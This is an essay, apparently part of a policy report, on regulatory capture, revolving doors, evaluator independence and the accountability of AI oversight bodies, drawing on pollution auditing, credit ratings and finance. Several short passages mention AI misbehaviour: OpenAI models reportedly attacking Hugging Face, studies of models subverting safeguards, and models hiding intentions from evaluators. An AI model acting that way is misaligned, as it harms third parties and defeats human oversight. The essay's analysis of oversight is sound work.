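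The risks of weak AI oversight are spread even more thinly than the cost of an oil quota, because nobody knows in advance whom an accident would hurt. Stigler's theory suggests that large developers might welcome a licence that smaller rivals cannot afford, but they could also gain if no licence were required. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, warns that groups threatened by AI could also capture a central AI regulator. For example, a profession losing work to AI might demand restrictions in the name of safety.

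### What would prove that a regulator is captured?

Stigler's article never used the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out, but it did much to spread the idea. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think people now see capture almost everywhere, often on thin evidence. They define it as a process in which an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone who alleges capture should do three things:

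- define the public interest in a way that others could show to be mistaken;
- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest;
- show that the industry wanted this change and did enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

Many accusations of capture fail because they show only that an industry benefited. Almost any regulation makes somebody richer, so researchers who follow Stigler's advice to infer a regulation's purpose from its effects will almost always find a beneficiary. In the US, large textile companies stopped asking for changes to a limit on cotton dust once they had paid to comply with it. The economist W. Kip Viscusi inferred that they now valued the limit as an obstacle to new competitors. Carpenter and Moss reply that the limit might also have survived because the public supported it, or because American laws are hard to change.

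Even a revealing document may be weaker evidence than it seems. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the commission that regulated railways. He predicted that it would come to share the railways' point of view. Scholars have quoted his letter ever since as evidence of capture, but it records only what one lawyer expected, and the commission might not have acted as he predicted.

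Carpenter suggests in an article for ProMarket that researchers could use the statutes Congress has passed as a measure of the public interest. This would work fairly well for New York's AI office, because the RAISE Act sets a fixed deadline for reporting safety incidents. If the office regularly excused late reports, it would be departing from the statute. To prove capture, a critic would also need evidence that developers had asked for this leniency and that their requests had influenced the office, since a shortage of staff could also explain it.

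The test is harder to apply to a body without a detailed statute. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) reports that in 2025 the US government gave its AI institute a greater focus on standards and innovation. Developers may have liked the change, but the new administration had its own reasons for it. Without evidence of what the companies did, the change does not pass the test.

This strict standard will miss some real cases, since a company that lobbies in private may leave no evidence. Carpenter and Moss accept this because they consider false accusations the more common mistake. A partly captured regulator may still do more good than none, although critics who see capture often want to abolish it. Carpenter and Moss call such cases "weak capture" and reserve "strong capture" for those where the public would be better off without the regulation or with a complete replacement.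 An AI testing body under some industry influence could still find dangerous flaws, but it would do more harm than good if its approval persuaded people to trust a model that it had not tested properly.

### The promise of a better job

Officials who hope to work for the companies they regulate might go easy on them. Economists call this the quid pro quo or rent-seeking theory. The opposite theory is that companies hire officials for their skill, so an ambitious official will try to look formidable.

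*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found strong evidence of favouritism at the US patent office, where many examiners later join the law firms that file applications. The study covered over a million applications, which the office assigns more or less at random to examiners within each specialist unit. Examiners approved 12.6% to 17.6% more applications from the firms that later hired them, an increase of 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points.

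Respect for those firms' work probably doesn't fully explain the examiners' favouritism. Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later inventors, which suggests that the inventions were less valuable. Examiners also favoured other firms in the same postal district as their future employer, where they might have hoped to find work. The favouritism was greater in years when firms were hiring more examiners. Examiners who later left for law firms also approved more applications from firms near their old university, while those who stayed at the patent office did not. Tabakovic and Wollmann emphasise that none of this requires an explicit deal.

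At the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, the prospect of a private job was associated with tougher enforcement. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) tracked 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers left for private law firms. Those who joined firms that often defended clients against the SEC had been more aggressive at the SEC. Compared with lawyers who joined a firm at the median for this specialisation, those who joined one at the 75th percentile had worked on cases with 28% higher damages. Their cases were also 6.8% more likely to involve criminal proceedings and 7.4% more likely to include charges against the chief executive.

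On some measures, however, enforcement was weaker when the lawyers who joined specialist firms had worked in Washington, close to senior SEC officials, or when their new firm employed many former SEC staff. In both cases, personal connections may have been worth more than a reputation for toughness.

The larger problem is that deHaan and colleagues could study only cases in which the SEC had already filed charges. An official could favour a company by dropping an investigation much earlier, and the SEC does not publish data on the people it investigates but never charges. Michael Smallberg of the Project on Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, made a similar objection in The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*. His group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before cases reached litigation.

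Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, studied the online CVs of more than 35,000 current and former bank supervisors and found that more of them moved to the private sector when enforcement was intense. This seems to count against the favouritism theory, which would predict more moves when enforcement was light. The researchers think banks want to hire people who understand the rules, which may give supervisors a reason to favour complicated rules over lax ones. But the data compare whole states and periods, so banks could still have hired the most lenient supervisors in a year of strict enforcement.

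*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014), the best comparison of banking regulators, finds a lot of leniency among US state supervisors but does not attribute it to the revolving door. US law makes federal and state supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered banks, usually every 12 or 18 months, which allows their ratings of the same bank to be compared. Federal supervisors lowered ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors. The gap was largest for management quality, where supervisors probably have the most discretion. States with more lenient supervisors also had more bank failures.

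Agarwal and colleagues found that state supervisors were more lenient when local unemployment was high and when the supervisors lacked money and skilled staff. The researchers found no support for the idea that the revolving door explained this leniency. Three of the four also wrote the study of supervisors' CVs, so the two results do not come from independent teams. A government that hosts a leading AI developer could be lenient for the same local reasons, even if none of its officials wanted a job with the developer.

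The patent study is the strongest evidence of favouritism because it compares how the same official treated different possible employers. But the other agencies may not have the same problem. A patent examiner pleases a law firm by granting its application, and supervisors approve most of these decisions with little scrutiny. An SEC trial lawyer works in public against skilled opponents, who can see how good the lawyer is.

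AI testers may have career reasons either to go easy on a company or to test its models rigorously. Only a few companies build the most capable models, so testers can easily guess where their next job might be, and much of their work is confidential. But finding a dangerous flaw that the developer missed is also an excellent way to demonstrate skill. Publishing results under the testers' names might therefore encourage rigorous testing, although it could also expose them to pressure from companies.

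### Influence without a job offer

A regulator may depend on a company for basic facts about its products. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance of AI turn to those who understand it, often the dominant companies. These companies can influence policy without lying, by describing the risks they already know how to manage and saying less about the others.

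Officials may also adopt an industry's outlook because they move in the same circles or admire the people who work there. In *Revolving Elites*, Cox and Thomas (2019) considered the research on ordinary SEC enforcement staff inconclusive. They were more worried about the heads of SEC divisions, whose moves to and from industry may bring cultural biases into the agency (summarised in CLS Blue Sky Blog, *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context*, 2025). This kind of influence is difficult to measure, and it would fail Carpenter and Moss's test unless the companies had cultivated it deliberately.

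In an early study of AI policy in the US, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts about how the industry exerts influence. Agenda-setting, which means influencing which questions officials consider, came up in 15 of the interviews. Advocacy came up in 13, influence over academic research in 10, the management of information in 9, and influence through status and through the media in 7 each. These counts show what worried a small group of experts, but not how often companies used each method or whether it worked.

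Later evidence casts doubt on the popular explanation that companies overwhelm officials with technical material. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues used a language model to extract the sources cited in 2,664 public comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI. Businesses cited fewer sources than any other group of organisations. Comments of the same length from universities, civil society groups, trade associations and government bodies contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did.

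Tran and colleagues conclude that companies probably do not capture regulators through the information in public comments alone. But their data do not cover private meetings, and a business might not need citations to be persuasive. They cite earlier research which found that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, had disproportionate influence on US rules in general. They also cite Yew and Judge, who argue that technical claims about AI safety can steer oversight towards voluntary standards that suit AI companies.

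Companies may influence oversight bodies more by controlling access to their models than by anything they write. Mehta reports that outside evaluators, including government institutes, often get less access than a developer's own testers. He proposes weighting testing hours by access, so that an hour with full access to a model's internals counts as one hour and an hour of sending it questions and reading its answers counts as 0.2. The weights are illustrative, but under them an institute's 1,000 hours of questioning a model from outside would count the same as 200 hours of testing by a company team with full access.

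An institute that relies on voluntary access to a company's models has a reason to avoid offending the company, which could refuse to share its next one. The institute's staff might tone down a report without being asked. A legal right of access would remove this threat. The US institute has no power to require reports of AI incidents.

### Two appointments

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds ambitious research, much of it involving AI. Its funding decisions can help or harm AI companies, although it does not supervise them. On 31 July 2026, officials learned that ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, intended to take a job at the AI developer Anthropic. He had previously advised the prime minister on AI. The government decided that he could do both jobs if he took no part in decisions that might benefit Anthropic and did not use ARIA's information to help the company.

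The new job became public on 2 September. The House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) followed two days later. In it, Chi Onwurah, chair of the science committee, described the job as a global lobbying role and said that keeping both posts created "a clear conflict of interest". She asked what assessment the government had made, and whether it would ever consider a conflict too serious to resolve through recusal (stepping aside from particular decisions).

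Clifford decided to resign from ARIA on 6 September, saying he did not want his new job to distract from the agency's work. Onwurah said that questions remained about the conflict of interest, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026). Science minister Chris McDonald (2026) replied that officials had followed the code of conduct for board members of public bodies and that a senior civil servant had agreed the safeguards. McDonald let Clifford stay until 6 November while the government arranged the search for a successor. During that time, ARIA could not agree any partnerships with Anthropic and had to report to the government every fortnight on how it was using the safeguards.

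Nothing in McDonald's reply suggests that Clifford favoured Anthropic. The case is mainly evidence that recusal does not suit the chair of a body with broad interests in AI. The transitional rules required him to stay out of any decision that could influence the wider AI sector in a way that gave Anthropic a disproportionate benefit. Such decisions are difficult to identify in advance, and a chair who steps aside from all the doubtful ones may miss much of the work. The government also approved the original arrangement before the public knew about it, so outsiders could object only afterwards.

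In 2025 the Irish government appointed a former Meta lobbyist as one of the country's three data protection commissioners. Meta has its European headquarters in Dublin, so the Irish authority leads most EU data protection cases against the company. The GDPR limits the other jobs commissioners can hold, but those limits do not require a ban on appointing people who used to work for a company the authority supervises.

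Previous work in industry does not necessarily make an official lenient. In a smaller sample, deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference between SEC lawyers who came from private law firms and those who did not. But this is weak reassurance about the Irish appointment, because a commissioner has much more power than a trial lawyer and can influence which cases the authority opens. People who complain about Meta may also doubt they will get a fair hearing, however the commissioner behaves.

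### Which safeguards help?

Waiting periods are a common response to the revolving door, but none of these studies shows that they make officials less lenient. Some US bank supervisors must wait a year before accepting any pay from a bank they supervised (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, quoted in Cochrane 2014). The SEC's rule for former senior officials is narrower. When Robert Khuzami, its head of enforcement, joined a law firm, he could not appear before the agency for a year, but he could still advise the firm's clients behind the scenes (POGO, *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm*).

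A long waiting period can also discourage good people from joining a regulator. In Liberty Street Economics' *Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2015), Lucca and his co-authors report that 88% of people who became bank supervisors in 1988 stayed in regulation for at least three years, compared with 64% of those who started two decades later. The best-educated left soonest. They warn that tighter restrictions alone could make it even harder to recruit and keep talented staff. Tabakovic and Wollmann also say their evidence of favouritism does not by itself justify a waiting period, because the hope of a private job may attract better examiners and make them work harder.

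AI testers' knowledge goes out of date quickly, so a company gains less from hiring them after a year's waiting period. This makes the waiting period more effective, but also harder on testers. A government could help by paying their salaries while they wait.

Recusal is more practical for a tester than for the head of an agency, because a colleague can take over the testing of a model. Mehta suggests that staff from AI companies could rotate through government expert groups under recusal rules. However, a tester who is recused from testing a former employer's model might still be too harsh on its competitors. Testers who own shares in any developer have a similar conflict, and requiring them to sell the shares would remove it while letting the agency keep their expertise.

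Disclosure does not stop people from changing jobs. Former SEC staff filed 789 notices over five years saying they intended to represent clients before the agency, sometimes within days of leaving, according to Chicago Booth's *Should We Stop Revolving Door*. The notices showed outsiders how common the practice was, but they came too late to reveal whether someone had been hoping for a job while still at the SEC. An AI body could require staff to report job discussions as soon as they begin, and stop them from working on that company's models. Even this would not catch a tester who was trying to impress several companies before talking to any of them.

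The case for in-house expertise has better support, although the evidence is indirect. Agarwal and colleagues found that supervisors with fewer resources were more lenient, which suggests that some apparent favouritism results from a lack of skill or time. Higher pay might help a body keep its experts, but these studies did not test this. Patent examiners earn about $75,000 to $104,000 after two years, while those with a law degree can start at up to $160,000 in private practice. Governments could close much of that gap, but they would struggle to match what leading AI companies pay.

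An AI body could also copy the patent office's practice of assigning work at random and add the serious second review that the office lacks. A company could not count on getting a friendly tester, and a tester who overlooked a flaw would risk a colleague finding it. Reviewing work twice requires a larger skilled staff, many of whom will have learned their skills at AI companies. A body that refused to hire them would have fewer conflicts of interest, but it might not know how to test the models properly.

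## Does it matter who chooses and pays the evaluator?

When a company chooses and pays its own evaluator, the evaluator may write a lenient report without being asked, because it wants to be hired again. The best evidence on changing this arrangement comes from factories in western India. Four economists took the choice of auditor away from the plants, and false reports fell by about 80%. But the economists changed several other things at the same time, so the drop may not be due to that alone.

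### An experiment with pollution auditors

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required its dirtier plants to file a yearly pollution audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures the plant's air and water pollution, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The plant chooses and pays the auditor. The safeguards were strict on paper. The regulator recertified auditors every two years and could strike off any who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

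Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost around 40,000 at a typical textile plant. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings. Working with the regulator, the researchers put about half of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, chosen at random, under new rules for two years:

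- Each plant had to accept an auditor whom the researchers assigned at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, which the researchers had raised for the study.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

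Near the end, the engineers also repeated readings at some of the plants under the ordinary rules. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles, including 73% with readings between 75% and 100% of the limit. The engineers found 19% in that range and 59% over the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

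The new rules cut these false readings by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules reported more pollution at the plants where the new ones applied, so better auditors do not explain the change. But some cheating continued. Auditors under the new rules placed 39% of plants just below the particle limit, compared with 14% in the engineers' readings.

The plants also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of this came from water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. The average reduction depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the ordinary rules, and capping the top 1% of readings lowers it to 0.11. The regulator's powers also mattered. In the year before the study, it had cut off water or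 electricity to about one plant in ten, so the plants had reason to fear an honest audit.

Every plant under the new rules got the whole package, so the results can't be credited to central payment alone or to any other single part. However, reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, exactly when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy. Tentative evidence also suggests that auditors became more honest at plants under the ordinary rules after engineers had recently checked their work elsewhere. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the experiment itself, but they suggest that checking and rewarding accuracy contributed to the results.

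Duflo and colleagues argue that fixed fees, repeat readings and random assignment depend on one another. An auditor with a fixed fee can still take a bribe if nobody repeats the readings. Repeat readings do little if plants can keep hiring lenient auditors, and random assignment fails if the fee doesn't cover the cost of an honest audit.

### Credit ratings and company accounts

Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely a borrower is to repay, offer a closer test of the effect of payment alone. They used to sell their ratings to investors. In 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds instead, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same for corporate bonds in 1974. In a 2012 study, John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average. After S&P switched,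 its ratings rose and the gap closed. The rise was concentrated in bonds that promised larger fees or had weaker credit, where an agency had most to gain from being generous.

Higher ratings are not necessarily wrong, but later research also points to a bias. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. It also matters who chooses the agency. Kalkar and colleagues describe how, before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that failed to get the top rating from one agency could go to another.

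Charging readers for AI safety reports would be difficult, because a report does the most good when anyone can read it, and few people will pay for one that others get for free. Rating agencies had a similar problem with investors who shared ratings.

In financial auditing, by contrast, companies still pay their auditors, but a separate body inspects them. The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had overlooked signs of fraud. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) notes that Andersen was also earning millions in consulting fees from Enron. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring a company's auditor and restricted the other services that auditors could sell to the same client. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects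 auditors and can fine them. Three former heads of the SEC also wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it.

In 2016, Phillip Lamoreaux tested the effect of inspection on auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States. Some governments had kept American inspectors out, so only some of these auditors faced inspection. The inspected auditors were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. Countries that admit inspectors may also differ in other ways from those that refuse them. But companies paid their own auditors in both groups, so the result suggests that inspection can improve an audit even when the audited company pays for it.

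### What evaluators agreed to in 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "employee-like access", and Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge. These evaluators would work inside the company and examine how it trains and uses its models, instead of testing only the finished product.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that a team from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, has begun to receive such access and will publish its own risk assessments. Anthropic thinks evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. It is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and with Accenture, a consulting firm that helps its clients adopt Anthropic's models. Accenture therefore has an interest in those models selling well, a milder version of Andersen's problem.

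OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in November (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). The arrangement looked much more restrictive than Altman had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce takes no fee, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and a workspace. Transluce's staff have six weeks to examine how well OpenAI's internal tests detect problems such as deception. OpenAI must approve each staff member and decides whether to grant any further access they request. Transluce may report publicly what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

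OpenAI sees the report before publication and may request the removal of confidential information. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though its staff will examine at least one. This gap is serious because an internal model may be more capable than any model on sale. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes that OpenAI's executives have not resolved. No one outside OpenAI and its foundation can order the company to provide more access.

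Apollo Research has six people inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to subvert the safeguards on them (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms under which OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so.

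The right to describe these limits lets readers discount the conclusions when they know evidence is missing, but it does not reveal what that evidence showed. Delay can also weaken a report. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. That makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but a long delay could keep a warning from the public until after the model's release.

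A developer can let an arrangement like this expire, so it rarely needs to end one early. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a deeper assessment in 2027 but have not agreed the details, so Transluce will be writing its first report while hoping for better access next time. An evaluator that refuses a fee still faces that pressure. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it, and quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

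METR has nevertheless criticised Anthropic in public. In February 2026 Anthropic published a report arguing that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that the report does not adequately support this claim. For a separate review, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR staff read the unredacted report and commented on what Anthropic had removed from the public version. METR kept its role and later gained deeper access. So an evaluator that the developer chose can publish unfavourable findings, at least when it values its reputation more than the developer's goodwill and the developer wants a credible reviewer.

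Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and OpenAI reportedly considered buying the company for over $5 billion. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work than outside scrutiny.

### Who else could choose and pay?

The main proposals and existing schemes differ in how much they leave to the developer.

| Design | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Who controls publication |
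|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | The developer | The developer | The developer reports to the EU's AI Office and publishes a summary where necessary |
| California's verification organisations | The developer, if it wants an evaluation | Usually the developer | Mostly the two parties, since a developer can avoid an evaluator that insists on publishing |
| Voluntary pooled fund | The fund | Developers, by agreement | The proposal leaves this open |
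| Compulsory levy | A fund administrator | Developers, by law | Every evaluation leads to a public statement, and the supervisor sees everything |
| Industry-run body | The body itself | Its members | The body, under rules that a government agency approves |
| Evaluators inside labs | The developer, unless a law says otherwise | Varies; some evaluators take no fee | The evaluator, after the developer's requests for redactions |

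Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to use qualified outside evaluators for the most capable models. The code makes exceptions, including for a developer that has searched and found nobody suitable. Because developers find and hire the evaluators themselves, the code creates demand for evaluators without making them less dependent on their clients.

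California's law SB 813 sets quality requirements for evaluators. To become an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that the government approves to check AI systems, an organisation must show the state that it has expertise, independence and documented methods. Illinois goes further by requiring the auditors of large frontier developers to be "financially independent" of them, although it names no authority to approve auditors. A scheme like California's can exclude the worst evaluators, but developers can still look for the most lenient one on the approved list.

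Approval could also bring political control. Under the federal draft bill of June 2026 that would pre-empt state laws, the US institute, CAISI, would license most of these organisations. A president who controls CAISI could then influence who qualifies. A second federal bill creates the same risk, because it would require the largest developers to be assessed every six months by organisations that the Commerce Department licenses.

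A pooled fund would separate developers from their evaluators. Koivula and Tlaie proposed that each developer contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million at the time. The fund would choose and pay the evaluators, and regularly change which of them worked with each company. They suggested that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, provide the initial money and that an independent non-profit run the fund. But a developer that disliked the results could stop contributing. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, has a trust that began with $130 million over six years. Meta cannot take that money back, but the board still depends on the company for more.

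Kalkar and colleagues would make the contributions compulsory. An administrator controlled by neither developers nor evaluators would collect the fees, choose evaluators by competence and pay them as they complete agreed stages of work. The fund would include a protected reserve for repeating tests. A company could object to an evaluator over a documented conflict of interest or lack of qualifications, but could not choose the replacement. This proposal comes closest to the Gujarat package, but lacks its bonus for accuracy. The fee has a precedent in the United States, where listed companies must pay for the board that oversees their auditors.

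### An industry-run regulator

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed in July 2026 that the industry run its own oversight body on the model of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private non-profit organisation that supervises more than 3,000 American brokerage firms and gets most of its funding from their fees. Almost any firm that trades securities for the public has to join. FINRA writes rules, inspects its members and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission must approve most of its rules and can overturn its penalties.

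The SEC's role makes this legal, because US courts let a private body help regulate other companies only if a government agency supervises it and has the final say. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a broker through a fast-track procedure before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court found that the broker would probably win its claim that FINRA was using government power without enough supervision. The ruling was preliminary and left FINRA in place, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2025.

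The broker also argued that FINRA's officials use executive power and must therefore come under the president's control, a question the appeals court did not settle. An AI body modelled on FINRA would face the same challenge. If judges treated it as part of the government, its leaders could lose their protection from dismissal, as members of the board that oversees auditors did in 2010, when the Supreme Court let the SEC remove them at will. If judges treated it as private, it would need a supervising agency, and after *Slaughter* the president could probably dismiss that agency's leaders. The AI body would therefore be less independent of politics than its private status suggests.

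An urgent order to halt a model's release would also be legally risky if the body could issue it without the agency's review, much like FINRA's fast-track expulsion.

A fund that only collects fees and hires evaluators is easier to defend in court. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a charge that telecoms companies must pay and that a private organisation helps to administer, with the Federal Communications Commission keeping the power to decide.

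An AI body would be harder to keep independent of industry than FINRA is. FINRA oversees thousands of brokers, so no single one matters much, but only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, and each would pay a large share of the body's budget. A majority of outside directors would help, but the member companies would still supply most of the money and technical knowledge, and they could threaten to leave if the scheme were voluntary.

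### Can the law require deep access?

Developers can object that only they have the money to test frontier models properly and the power to let evaluators see how those models work. The objection about money is weak, since Koivula and Tlaie estimate that developers' contributions would be similar to what large American companies pay for financial audits. Developers could also contribute computing power, as OpenAI is doing for Transluce, without choosing who uses it.

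Access is a more serious problem. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught this, because it arose much earlier in development. Evaluators therefore need to see training and internal use, which happen on the company's own computers.

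That is a good argument for putting evaluators inside companies, but not for letting companies choose them. Amodei compared the idea to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees, but a bank cannot choose or dismiss its supervisors. In November he called for legislation that would put evaluators inside frontier labs. Such a law could give evaluators the same security if it also took away the developer's power to choose and dismiss them.

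Other laws already give outsiders access to a company without letting the company choose them. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order an expert review of a financial firm and appoint the expert, at the firm's expense. The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to data from large online platforms, and a platform that objects must propose an alternative. Kalkar and colleagues suggest a similar system for AI, in which an arbitrator would settle disputes about access. An evaluator could also formally report that the evidence was insufficient, so that a company could not pass by withholding information.

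A legal right would give evaluators access to files and models more easily than it would get employees to talk. Engineers often know which test results looked odd, and a company that resents its evaluator can follow the law without volunteering that information. Disputes would also have to be settled quickly, since leading developers release a new model about every two months. Developers are reasonably concerned about security, because each additional person with access could leak a model or trade secrets. A public authority could vet evaluators for security risks, so that developers could not use security as an excuse to reject critical ones.

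The shortage of evaluators is the biggest obstacle to copying the Gujarat experiment. It had 42 audit firms in its first year and 34 in its second, but few organisations can assess a frontier model in depth. METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Choosing at random among three or four organisations, whose staff often know people at the AI companies, would not make any of them much less dependent on those companies. A levy could pay to train more evaluators, but that would take years.

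Re-checks could start sooner, while developers still pay for the original tests. A public body could have a second team repeat a fifth of the tests without telling the first team which ones. This would work well for testing whether a model can break into a computer network, but less well for testing whether it hides its intentions. Both teams might miss the same deception, and if they disagreed, there is no equivalent of a pollution sample to show which team is right.

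## How can a body answer to the public without taking orders?

An oversight body that nobody can direct may still make bad decisions, and voters cannot remove the people who make them. Older institutions answer to the public through goals set in law, published reasons and hearings in parliament. In a few countries the government can also overrule the central bank, but only through a formal order that parliament sees. An AI regulator could work similarly, provided the government's order can change a decision about releasing a model but never the test results behind it.

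### The case against strong independence

Suppose a regulator finds that a new model would speed up the search for medicines but also help criminals break into hospital networks. Tests can estimate both effects but can't determine how many break-ins a new medicine is worth, and the benefits and harms may fall on different people. An official with a secure term who blocks the model decides that trade-off for everyone, which is why Germany told EU judges that such officials should take instructions from an elected government.

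The official may also be wrong. Britain's AI institute said in 2024 that evaluations could not give confident assurance that a system was safe, as Relins and Birks (2026) note in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*. A verdict of "safe" therefore depends partly on judgement, which weakens the case for leaving it to experts alone. Relins and Birks, who write about policing, instead want an independent national body with the authority to decide when police forces can use general-purpose AI responsibly.

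A powerful regulator could also abuse its position. It would see unreleased models, security flaws and trade secrets from every leading developer. An official could delay a licence until a company stopped criticising the regulator or changed how its model answered questions about the government. The rules that protect honest officials from ministers would also protect an official who did this.

Secrecy would make such abuse hard to detect. In *Unelected Power* (2018), Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, criticises bank supervision as a "trust us" regime. Supervisors insist that they cannot publish what they know about a bank's condition, so parliament cannot judge their work until a bank fails. An AI regulator could reduce the danger by collecting less information. Mehta, for example, designed a format for reporting dangerous capabilities that gives government experts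 enough to act on without requiring trade secrets. The law could also forbid the regulator to use what it learns for anything except safety, and let an outside auditor read its files.

### Which decisions can politicians give away?

Tucker thinks elected politicians have given away too much power. Voters can keep their trust in the system of government by sacking a government that fails, but they cannot sack a regulator, so its failures may slowly damage that trust. He would give a task to a body outside daily politics only if the public broadly agrees on the task's purpose, the government cannot credibly promise to pursue it, and the task involves no big choices about basic values or about who gains and who loses. The legislature must then set a clear goal, so that outsiders can tell whether the body is meeting it.

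*Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, published in The Regulatory Review, argues that expertise alone does not justify independence, because experts can publish advice and leave the decision to politicians. It also argues that giving a regulator a specific goal makes it harder for politicians to shape policy through appointments. This matters because governments appoint more allies to the regulators that the law protects best.

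By Tucker's standard, a law that required an independent regulator to make AI "safe and beneficial" would give the regulator far too much power. Hardly anyone wants AI to help build biological weapons, so a law could more safely require the regulator to block any model that gives substantial help with one in a published test. Politicians would still have to decide what to do about models that threaten jobs, because people disagree about the aim. Hacking is a harder case, since the same model can find software flaws for criminals and for the people who fix them.

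A narrow goal could make a regulator neglect other dangers, as some central banks did before 2008. Mehta borrows "guided discretion", a compromise from banking rules. The authority publishes a standard figure for how quickly leading developers' models are becoming more capable. It must respond to this figure in public but makes the final decision itself.

### Accountability without daily control

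The *Bank of England Act 1998* shows how to set goals for an independent body. Section 11 requires the Bank to maintain price stability and, "subject to that", to support the government's economic policy, including its aims for growth and employment. The Treasury defines price stability, so an elected minister chooses the target and the Bank chooses the interest rate. The words "subject to that" put price stability first. Without such a ranking, a regulator with duties to promote both safety and innovation could defend almost any decision.

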